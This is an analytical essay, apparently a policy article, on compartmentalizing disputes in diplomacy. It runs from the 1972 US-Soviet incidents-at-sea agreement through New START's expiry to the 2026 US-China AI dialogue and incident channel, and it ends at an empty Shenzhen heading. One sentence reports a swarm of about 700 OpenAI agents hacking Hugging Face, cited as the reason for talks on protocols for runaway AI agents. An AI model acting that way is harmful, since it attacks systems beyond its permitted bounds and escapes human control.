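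But the American officials in the best position to know agreed that incidents had become less common. Lehman said in 1985 that they were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Détente cannot easily explain the decline, because relations had been bad for more than five years by then. According to *Cold War at sea*, Winkler's doctoral dissertation, changes in American policy and strategy had also brought the two fleets into contact more often. The agreement probably reduced incidents, but nobody has a reliable figure for the reduction.

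### From the October war to the Korean airliner

The agreement was 16 months old when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo partly credits the agreement for the lack of serious incidents between them. The confrontation was still dangerous, and Goldstein and Zhukov's *A Tale of Two Fleets* found that Russian sources made it look more dangerous than most people had realised. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger later asked for a study of how a battle between the fleets might have gone, which became the CIA's *Outcomes of Hypothetical US-Soviet Naval Engagements During the 1973 Middle East Crisis* (1974). The rules made it less likely that a captain would mistake a manoeuvre for an attack, but they could not stop Nixon or Brezhnev from ordering an attack. The annual reviews continued despite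 the crisis, and Weinel flew to Moscow for the next one in 1974.

After the invasion of Afghanistan, some American officials wanted to postpone the 1980 review, due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Pentagon civilians had already considered delaying it or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. In April, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around USS Harlan County, a landing ship watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that Admiral Thomas Hayward, the navy's top officer, considered postponing the meeting, and that Vice Admiral Sylvester Foley asked the Pentagon to approve a 90-day delay if Hayward wanted one.

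M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against postponing the review. He said Soviet officials could call a postponement a breach of the agreement and insist on renegotiating it. He also pointed out that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, so the Harlan County incidents were a reason to hold it. The Pentagon did not approve the delay, and the delegation went to Moscow.

But Carter's officials shortened the meeting from ten days to five and dropped the usual goodwill tour. Reagan's officials kept these restrictions in 1981, according to a State Department memorandum in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Navy* file. The Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. In 1982 Weinberger barred the American delegation from travelling overnight outside Moscow. In 1980 the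 new arrangements annoyed Soviet officers, who kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan, but they continued to attend.

In September 1983 Soviet ships harassed American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage of the Korean airliner. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. Foley, by then commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets that if the agreement meant anything they should "cut it out," and said they did. An American admiral at the 1984 review found the Soviet officers eager to restore confidence. The navies did not delay or shorten anything over the airliner, even though the Soviet government was still refusing to apologise for shooting it down.

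### The killing of Major Nicholson

On 24 March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American liaison officer. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept a small liaison mission in the other's part of Germany under arrangements dating from the 1940s, and their members openly observed military activity. NZPA's *Shooting leads to talks* reports that Washington called the shooting unprovoked, while the Soviet government said Nicholson had illegally photographed a military installation and was fleeing.

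At first the killing led to more military contact. Within a week, Shultz and Dobrynin agreed that the two countries' army commanders in Europe would meet to discuss how to avoid such incidents. Senior officers held an unannounced meeting on 12 April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). But the United States boycotted a reunion of American and Soviet veterans at the Elbe River and withdrew from two commemorations in Austria, which the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Withdraws From Two WWII Events With Soviets* linked to Nicholson's death.

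Weinberger then extended the protest to the naval review, due to open in Washington in June. He kept the review but cancelled its social events and other informal activities because the Soviet government had neither apologised nor paid compensation. The Soviets then pulled out. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense* reported that he had not consulted Shultz or the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, and had overruled the navy's objections.

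Soviet officers had accepted similar restrictions from 1980 to 1983, and it is not clear why they refused this time. They may have refused because nobody officially explained the change to them. The navies probably did hold the 1985 review later. They called their 2012 meeting the 40th annual review, which fits only if they had held one for every year since 1973. The rules at sea stayed in force throughout.

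### The hotline and the other agreements

The two governments built up several other arrangements with similar purposes.

| Arrangement | What it provided |
|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963; upgraded under a 1984 agreement | Written messages between the leaders; the upgrade let them send documents and maps by fax |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Immediate warning of a nuclear accident or unauthorised launch that could start a war; advance notice of some missile tests |
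| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Permanently staffed offices in Washington and Moscow that exchanged notices, for instance of missile launches |
| Agreement on dangerous military activities, 1989 | Rules for forces operating near each other, covering accidental border crossings, lasers and interference with command communications |

Suspending a hotline would be a poor punishment, because leaders need it most during a quarrel. Bouchard (1988), in *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, writes that Johnson used the Washington–Moscow hotline in August 1964, after North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer, although many accounts date its first use in a crisis to the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The two governments agreed to upgrade it in July 1984, about eight months after the Soviet Union walked out of the INF talks.

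### Why the naval agreement lasted

One explanation is that both navies benefited, though in different ways. American officers wanted Soviet crews to stop endangering their ships. Soviet officers also gained standing. Dennis Blair, an American official who had followed the reviews from the beginning, said in 1981 that the Soviets valued them more than the Americans did, as "a membership badge in the superpower navy club." This is an American reading of Soviet motives, but it could explain why Soviet officers worked so hard to restore confidence in 1984 and why losing the social events in 1985 offended them.

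In his dissertation, Winkler gives much of the credit to the naval officers who ran the agreement. He finds that they changed the two navies' behaviour more successfully than diplomats using ordinary channels. The officers could discuss a particular manoeuvre without defending their governments' foreign policy. But they did not always protect the agreement. In 1980 the navy's chief considered postponing the review, and a legal adviser argued for holding it. In 1985 the navy wanted to keep the usual format, but Weinberger overruled it.

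The agreement also did not limit either country's forces, so senators had no reason to complain that Soviet leaders had won an advantage. It attracted little publicity, so presidents faced little pressure to abandon it. These features helped, but they cannot fully explain why the agreement survived. The scientific exchange agreements had the same features, and the specialists who ran those programmes often found them useful, but Carter and Reagan still cut the programmes severely.

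The consequences of stopping explain the difference better. When Reagan let the space agreement expire, researchers lost projects over several years. If the navies had abandoned their rules, sailors could have died in the next encounter, and bad relations made such encounters more dangerous. Harassing a ship also brought little lasting gain, and the other navy could see it at once and respond in kind. Such an agreement can hold without being tied to another issue. The naval agreement also renewed automatically every three years unless one government gave notice, so a president could not end it just by letting it expire.

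Governments were more tempted to postpone a single review meeting than to abandon the agreement itself. A postponement did much less harm, because crews would keep following the rules in the meantime.

### Did it survive because it demanded so little?

A sceptic could say that the two governments kept the agreement because they had given up almost nothing. The agreement did not remove any weapons or set a minimum distance between ships, and it did not cover submarine encounters, which were among the most secret and dangerous. On this view, its survival is weak evidence that rivals can protect an agreement that requires real sacrifices.

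The Black Sea incident of February 1988 shows one of the agreement's limits. Two American warships sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed, to assert a right of passage, and Soviet warships deliberately rammed them. The agreement applied only on the high seas and had not settled who could sail where.

Yet the annual review helped with this dispute too. At that summer's meeting, a Soviet admiral complained that such voyages were needlessly provocative. His American counterpart, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. In a joint statement in September 1989, the Soviet Union accepted that warships could pass through territorial waters without giving notice or asking permission, and the United States acknowledged that it no longer needed to demonstrate the right so provocatively.

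The agreement's survival is indeed weak evidence about agreements that limit forces. Still, for a small sacrifice, it reduced the risk of a collision that could have killed dozens of sailors and started a crisis neither government wanted. Eleven other NATO countries later signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union.

The reviews continued with Russia after the Cold War. The two navies met in Naples in June 2016, when American officials were complaining about close Russian approaches, as Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reported. They met again in Moscow in May 2021, after the pandemic prevented a 2020 meeting, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

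### The 1998 consultations with China

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It set up regular meetings about safety at sea but did not include detailed rules like those of 1972. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot was lost, and China held the American crew for 11 days. The two sides did not discuss the collision under the agreement until September, at a special meeting in Guam.

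Besides how to fly safely, the United States and China disagreed about whether a military may gather intelligence in another country's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where that country controls the resources. The United States believes this is allowed, while China says it may restrict it. Like the US Navy, the Soviet navy operated around the world, including off the American coasts, and wanted much the same freedom of navigation, so both could benefit from making surveillance safer. China, however, wanted American surveillance near its coast to stop, and rules that made it safer might also have made it easier to continue.

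Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer who worked on the 1998 negotiations, opposed giving China an agreement like the Soviet one. He pointed out that much of the harassment did not come from China's navy. In March 2009 two cargo ships, working with three Chinese government vessels, tried to snag the cable that the American surveillance ship Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of the ship. An agreement between the two navies would not have covered the cargo ships. The Soviets had valued their agreement partly because it treated them as equals, and Pedrozo argued that China's navy was too weak to deserve the same treatment. That argument has lost much of its force since 2012 as China's navy has grown.

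The meetings with China were often cancelled, mainly because both governments used military contacts to express displeasure. The United States cut back contacts after the 2001 collision. China suspended military exchanges over American arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008 and January 2010, and in 2022, again over Taiwan, it cancelled the maritime consultations themselves. In December 2020 Chinese officers did not appear for a scheduled online session after a dispute about the agenda. The 1998 agreement provided for little besides meetings, so cancelling them was a visible protest, and Chinese leaders may have thought it would do China little immediate harm.

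In 2014 the United States and China added written rules for encounters between their ships, and later for their aircraft. Eurasia Review's commentary *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* describes these rules as ambiguous and voluntary. The rules also provide for a yearly assessment of incidents, which takes place under the 1998 consultations and so can be cancelled with them.

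## Have Russia and China accepted separation of issues since the Cold War?

Russia and China have both rejected the separation of issues as a principle, although each has kept some arrangements going while suspending others. American officials repeatedly asked for this separation between 2021 and 2024, seeking talks with Russia on nuclear weapons despite the war in Ukraine, and with China on climate change, military safety and nuclear weapons despite the dispute over Taiwan.

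### Russia suspends New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. For years it was a good example of compartmentalization. Inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and stopped only in March 2020, because of the pandemic. In February 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years.

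Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and that August it barred American inspectors from carrying out inspections under the New START treaty. According to DW's *New START*, Russia's stated reason was that Western sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to reach the United States, not that Washington was supporting Ukraine. If so, this was spillover, since the sanctions were not aimed at the treaty. But travel was not the only problem. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that Russia postponed a November meeting in Cairo about inspections the day before it was due to start, citing a decision "at the political level."

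On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START treaty. He said Washington would have to stop supporting Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms talks before Russia would resume participation. The Russian Foreign Ministry called arms control "inseparable from the geopolitical, military and strategic reality." Secretary of State Antony Blinken answered that the United States would discuss strategic arms "irrespective of anything else going on in the world."

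An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, argued that Russian leaders thought Washington valued New START enough to cut its aid to Ukraine. PISM's *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023), from a Polish research institute, also described the suspension as pressure over Ukraine, but noted that an arms race would cost Russia more than the United States. American aid continued, so the pressure failed.

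Russia refused inspections and data exchanges, but it promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits and continued to give notice of missile launches and major nuclear exercises under agreements from 1988 and 1989. Those notices reduce the risk that either side will mistake a test for an attack, and like the 1972 naval rules, they survived the dispute.

### Sullivan's offer and Moscow's refusal

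On 2 June 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, offered Russia nuclear talks without preconditions. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association* (Sullivan, 2023), he proposed starting on a framework to replace New START "rather than waiting to resolve all of our bilateral differences." He said that Cold War rivals could compartmentalize nuclear stability even if they cooperated on little else. His description fits July 1978 and September 1983, but not August 1968, or November 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out.

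The day before the speech, the United States had stopped sending Russia the treaty's daily notices about missiles and bombers, barred Russian inspectors and withheld missile-test data. Washington was responding in kind to Russian breaches of the same treaty, so this was not linkage.

Russia's first reaction was friendly. Bugos reported that Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called Sullivan's remarks "important and positive," and that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Moscow would consider a formal proposal. Washington sent one in September. On 2 December the Foreign Ministry rejected it as "unacceptable," saying the United States showed no interest in a settlement in Ukraine that Russia could accept. Flatoff and Kimball (2024), in *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*, quote the reply and report that a White House official, Pranay Vaddi, was disappointed not to receive even a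 counterproposal.

Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov publicly dismissed the offer on 18 January 2024 (Isachenkov, 2024, *Russia's foreign minister rejects a US proposal to resume talks*). He did not rule out future talks, but he made them conditional on the West abandoning what he called its policy of undermining Russia's interests, according to the Arms Control Association. He also stood by Russia's December 2021 proposals on European security (TASS, *Russia told US in December its strategic stability proposals are unacceptable*).

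### The Russian case against separation

The fullest statement of the Russian view is *Against Compartmentalization* (2023), an article that the PIR Center, a Moscow institute on nuclear policy, published in the newspaper Kommersant. It starts from the premise that arms control is meant to prevent war between nuclear powers. For Russia, it argues, the likeliest cause of such a war is the conflict on its own border, not the number of warheads on long-range missiles, so limiting the warheads while NATO arms Ukraine would leave the main danger in place.

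The rest of the argument is that separate talks would help the United States more than Russia. The risk of nuclear war is one of the few things that make Washington cautious about helping Ukraine. If separate talks reduced that risk, the United States would be safer and could press Russia harder in Ukraine, while Russia would have given up some of its leverage and got nothing there in return. The Foreign Ministry objected to inspections in particular, saying that Washington had helped Ukraine attack bases covered by the treaty and that it was cynical to then demand access to them.

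The PIR Center also rejected Sullivan's history. It argued that the superpowers had no agreed rules during the early Cold War, so even a narrow agreement was valuable. By 2023 they had launch notices, risk-reduction centres and the treaty's ceilings, so there was less to gain from talking. The institute also argued that the Soviet Union had lost by dividing security into separate issues, because this had ended with NATO on Russia's borders and Washington abandoning treaties that Soviet diplomats had worked hard to obtain. It wanted one negotiation covering NATO's expansion, all strategic weapons, and British and French forces. Russia was offering "a set lunch, not a choice of dishes from the menu." This was a package offer, like Gorbachev's at Reykjavik.

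The first part of this argument is strong. A war that draws in NATO is more likely to lead to nuclear use than a small difference in warhead numbers, and this is the kind of connection between subjects that Haas described. The part about leverage is weaker. Russians would also die in a nuclear war, so lowering the risk benefits Moscow as well as Washington. The leverage also failed, since the United States kept supporting Ukraine. And Russian officials did sometimes discuss nuclear danger separately. In November 2022, for instance, the director of the CIA met Russia's foreign intelligence chief in Ankara and warned him against using nuclear weapons.

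Putin later made an offer that fits badly with Russia's insistence on negotiating issues as a package. On 22 September 2025, he proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. The war in Ukraine was still going on, and he did not ask for a settlement first. By then the limits were about to end, so Russia stood to lose them.

### After the treaty expired

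New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legally binding limit on deployed US or Russian strategic weapons (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). In its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026), the Russian Foreign Ministry complained that Washington had never formally answered Putin's offer and declared that neither country was bound any longer. Trump rejected the offer on the day the treaty expired and said experts should work on a better treaty, according to the Cyprus Mail (2026).

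By late September there was no sign that either side had deployed extra warheads or launchers, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). American officials denied that the two governments had an informal agreement, so each may have seen no urgent reason to add more.

Russian officials gave mixed signals about new arms control talks with the United States. In June, Ryabkov said a full dialogue would require, among other things, a change in American policy towards Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026)). In September, Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday." In October, Ryabkov saw no basis for them but thought the two countries had decent prospects for cooperation on energy (Mironov's *В МИД не видят возможности для возобновления диалога с США о стратстабильности* (2026)). Russia was thus willing to separate business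 from arms control, but it still tied arms control to the rest of the relationship.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In a joint declaration, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration also left out the war in Ukraine. Meduza's *Xi Jinping calls for total elimination of nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that Xi called for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons, a goal too distant to commit him to anything soon.

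The three leaders could keep Ukraine out of the declaration because they promised nothing difficult in it. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply. The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect nuclear arms-control dialogue to resume (RIA Novosti, *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям*, 2026).

### China and the climate "oasis"

Chinese leaders have objected to separating issues even on climate change, where the two countries' interests are unusually close. On 1 September 2021 Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke by video link to John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, who was in Tianjin. Wang said that climate cooperation could not be separated from wider relations. The Americans hoped it could be an oasis in the relationship, he said, but an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn to desert too. He asked Washington to act on lists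 of complaints that Chinese officials had handed over in July, which included complaints about sanctions on Chinese officials. Kerry replied that the climate was not a geostrategic weapon.

Ten weeks later, the two governments issued a joint climate declaration at the UN conference in Glasgow. By then Washington had met one item on the lists, as American prosecutors had let Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive detained in Canada, go home. Most of the other complaints were still unresolved. Wang had warned of a risk to climate cooperation, and perhaps made a threat, but he had not set a condition that prevented it.

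China carried out the threat in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. On 5 August the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced eight measures. It cancelled talks between regional military commanders and between defence officials, as well as the maritime safety consultations. It suspended climate talks, along with cooperation on returning illegal migrants, legal assistance, transnational crime and illegal drugs. Kerry objected that stopping climate talks punished the whole world, not the United States.

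| What China stopped | Stopped | Resumed | What brought it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | August 2022 | Leaders agreed to resume in November 2022 | Biden and Xi's meeting in Bali |
| Defence officials' talks | August 2022 | January 2024, after 17 months | Biden and Xi's meeting in California, November 2023 |
| Maritime safety consultations | August 2022 | April 2024, after 20 months | The same meeting |
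| Regional commanders' talks | August 2022 | September 2024, after 25 months | The same meeting |
| Counternarcotics | August 2022 | New working group, January 2024 | The same meeting, and the end of American trade restrictions on a Chinese police institute |
| Return of migrants | August 2022 | Large charter flight, June 2024 | Separate talks between the two governments |
| Arms-control consultations | July 2024 | No new round announced at Shenzhen in November 2026 | Nothing so far |

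The two governments said less about legal assistance and transnational crime, so it is harder to date their return.

No change in US policy on Taiwan led China to resume the suspended contacts. The next speaker, Kevin McCarthy, did meet Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of going to Taipei, but the large military exercises China held around the island after Pelosi's visit are a likelier reason for this caution than the loss of climate talks. The contacts resumed when Xi wanted a steadier relationship. Washington did, however, lift the trade restrictions it had imposed on the police institute in 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang, in exchange for China's help against fentanyl.

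### The arms-control talks of 2023 and 2024

China and the United States had never had much nuclear dialogue. In his June 2023 speech, Sullivan complained that Beijing had not shown that it was willing to separate nuclear stability from the rest of the relationship. That November, the two countries held a rare consultation on arms control, which produced no concrete progress, according to CSIS's *The Uncertain Future of U.S.-Russia Arms Control*. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that it had halted discussion of a second round because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

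The arms sales may have been a reason or an excuse. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), and China does not want limits that would keep it in third place. American officials had already said in May that China had given no real answer to their proposals from the first round, so China lost little by stopping the talks.

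China still allowed some military communication. In September 2024, two months after the halt, it notified the United States before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific. The same month, the two countries' regional commanders held their first call since Pelosi's visit.

### Why the aggrieved side prefers linkage

A government that feels wronged often cannot respond effectively on the same issue. China could not stop Pelosi's aircraft or an American arms sale without risking war, and Russia could not match Western financial sanctions. But each could withhold talks that Washington wanted.

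Suppose, to use invented numbers, that nuclear talks are worth 5 to the United States and 2 to Russia. If Russia refuses them, it loses 2 and the United States loses 5, which makes refusal attractive as a protest. But refusal changes American policy only if the United States values what Russia wants it to give up at less than 5, and it valued supporting Ukraine far more than that.

Separating issues also favours the side that chooses which ones to discuss. The PIR Center complained that since the 1990s the West had picked out its own concerns and presented them as shared. China has made a similar objection to making American surveillance near its coast safer. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

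The side that needs the talks less seems more likely to use linkage, whether or not it is the weaker side. Putin's offer of September 2025 fits this pattern, since he asked to keep one subject separate once he wanted the agreement himself. Nixon tied arms talks to Vietnam when the United States had by far the larger economy, and Soviet officials objected in terms much like Blinken's.

### Has Washington kept issues apart?

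The United States has only partly followed its own request to keep issues separate. It suspended arms-control dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, as the Spanish magazine Atalayar noted, so in 2023 Sullivan was offering to resume talks that Washington had stopped as a penalty. In February 2023 Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing because a Chinese surveillance balloon had crossed the United States, and he did not go until June. He was under heavy pressure in Congress, but Chinese leaders could likewise cite pressure from public anger over Taiwan.

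Sanctions on individuals caused a more awkward problem. The United States sanctioned Li Shangfu in 2018 for buying Russian aircraft and missiles. He became China's defence minister in March 2023, when Washington was trying to restore military contacts. Sullivan's message to China's military that June was "ready to talk when you're ready to talk," according to Breaking Defense's *White House pushes P-5 agreement on missile launch notification* (2023). The same week, Li refused to meet Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin in Singapore. As American officials pointed out, the sanctions did not legally prevent a meeting, but Li would have had to sit down as an equal with a government that was still punishing him. Xi removed him that October, and high-level military contacts resumed within two months.

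The sanctions were probably not the only obstacle, because China had cancelled military talks before Li took office. Governments can also meet people they have sanctioned when they want to. China sanctioned Marco Rubio twice in 2020, when he was a senator, but Wang Yi met him in Malaysia in July 2025, when Rubio was secretary of state. The United States sanctioned Lavrov in 2022, and Blinken spoke to him in New Delhi a year later.

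By 2026 Washington was setting a condition of its own. On 4 February, the day before New START expired, Rubio said real arms control was impossible without China (Kimball, 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*). The condition has a military rationale, since American planners have to deter both Russia and China. But China refuses to join, and Russia answers that Britain and France should then join too. Sebenius's warning about adding issues applies equally to adding countries. Russia and the United States could have kept limits that suited them both, but the Trump administration made those limits conditional on China's participation, which China had already refused.

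## How are the US–China AI talks tied to trade, chips and Taiwan?

In 2024 China halted arms-control talks with the United States because of US arms sales to Taiwan. In 2026 the two governments opened talks on AI risks and assigned them to the officials who negotiate tariffs. As of early December 2026, no other dispute had visibly stopped the AI talks, but the two sides had settled few details, and a session they had planned for November may not have taken place.

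### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden administration officials and Chinese diplomats first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed risks, and the Chinese side also objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments then did not hold another official session for more than two years, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called remarkable given how quickly AI was developing.

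In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree despite the halt in arms-control talks because the principle committed neither country to negotiations, limits or inspections.

### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. Xiao writes that Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they discussed the idea without formalising it.

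According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), Chinese leaders also wanted to extend the trade war truce, head off new American tariffs and export controls, and get the United States to restrain Taiwan. By July, American and Chinese officials were preparing for a second summit, in Washington. Asia Times (2026) expected AI risks and intellectual property to top the agenda, and reported that Chinese state media thought the United States wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race.

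The intellectual-property dispute became public shortly before the AI talks. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation "groundless." At about the same time Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American side, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026).

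The talks went ahead anyway. On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's side of the trade negotiations, in New York. They agreed to keep talking about AI, and Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The list of results that China published after the summit later that week does not mention distillation. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that later meetings could take up such sensitive subjects once the two sides trusted each other more. American officials may have raised distillation privately, but they did not delay the AI dialogue until the issue was settled.

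The format of the talks may have changed. On 4 September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. When officials met, they discussed both trade and AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes economic and trade consultations led by He, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, and mentions AI only in its last sentence. Chinese state radio (2026) said the AI dialogue had taken place under the trade consultation mechanism. *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026) quotes Bessent describing a "very successful engagement with the Chinese on trade and AI." Officials may still have held a separate session on AI that day.

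### Two official texts

Trump received Xi at the White House later that week, and both governments then published lists of what the leaders had agreed on. The Chinese list is in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The American list is in a White House fact sheet, quoted below from Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

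| Subject | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents |
| Critical minerals | Not listed | Work continues on American concerns about shortages |

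The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, and Xi was still using "AI" in November. The name hardly matters for safety, but the difference shows that the White House announced a joint decision that Chinese officials did not follow.

Both governments listed the AI dialogue alongside trade agreements. The fifth item on China's list covers a plan for each country to cut tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods and an extension of the trade truce. The seventh covers AI, and the eighth covers two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo. No item is conditional on another, so this was not a package offer. Chips and Taiwan are not on China's list.

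Taiwan may still be part of the talks indirectly. In May, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the two presidents wanted a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity." By September they had added "respect" before those words. Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) that respect covered territorial integrity and each side's "core interests," which for China include Taiwan. He said fairness meant not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage." Nixon and Brezhnev made a similar promise in 1972 and soon disagreed about what it required. Chinese officials could later say that an arms sale or a chip rule had violated the terms on which they agreed to talk about AI, though they had not said so by November.

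### The AI incident channel

The day after the New York meeting, Bessent described the channel as an emergency hotline. He hoped the two governments would discuss protocols covering runaway AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報). He had in mind a July incident in which a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI.

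Officials left most of the details for later. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

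Lack of time may explain this better than any quarrel. Someone close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a Chinese state-media commentary account, that the September schedule had been very tight and that the two countries planned to work on specific questions in November. The account listed issues the two countries needed to settle, including what counts as a serious risk, which events to report, how quickly to report them, and what to do if one side failed to report.

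The two governments also seem to want different things from the dialogue. Yuyuan Tantian argued that more countries should have a say in AI governance. But Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). This disagreement is about AI itself, so keeping trade and Taiwan out of the talks would not resolve it.

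Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires the two sides only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. The American and Soviet navies treated their 1972 agreement the same way. But an alert system works only if the other side answers, and in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

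### Tariffs and chips before Shenzhen

The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, just before the leaders' next meeting. Bessent and He discussed it in New York, and at the Washington summit the two governments extended it to 10 January 2027. Nothing published suggests that either side asked for something on AI in return. But the extension prevented a tariff fight in the month the governments had chosen for the next AI exchange.

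In a speech in New York on 10 November that covered trade, investment and AI, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said that Washington wanted "to de-risk, not to decouple" from China (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). Two days later, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily (2026) accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for AI cooperation while restricting technology exports. It still supported dialogue and did not make lifting the restrictions a condition.

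On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions, taking steps to limit China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Trump was due in Shenzhen that week, which gave Chinese leaders an obvious opportunity to protest by cancelling or downgrading the AI talks. Instead, Xi met him at the airport, and they talked for an hour on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

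As far as the public record shows, the dispute over H200 chips also did not affect the AI talks. The H200, made by the American company Nvidia, is the most advanced AI chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence. Bessent said after the summit that Trump had taken a "very firm line" against selling anything better, and that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he was right, Washington would gain little by offering more H200 licences in exchange for a concession on AI safety. Better chips, or continued remote access to them, might be worth much more to China.

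### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

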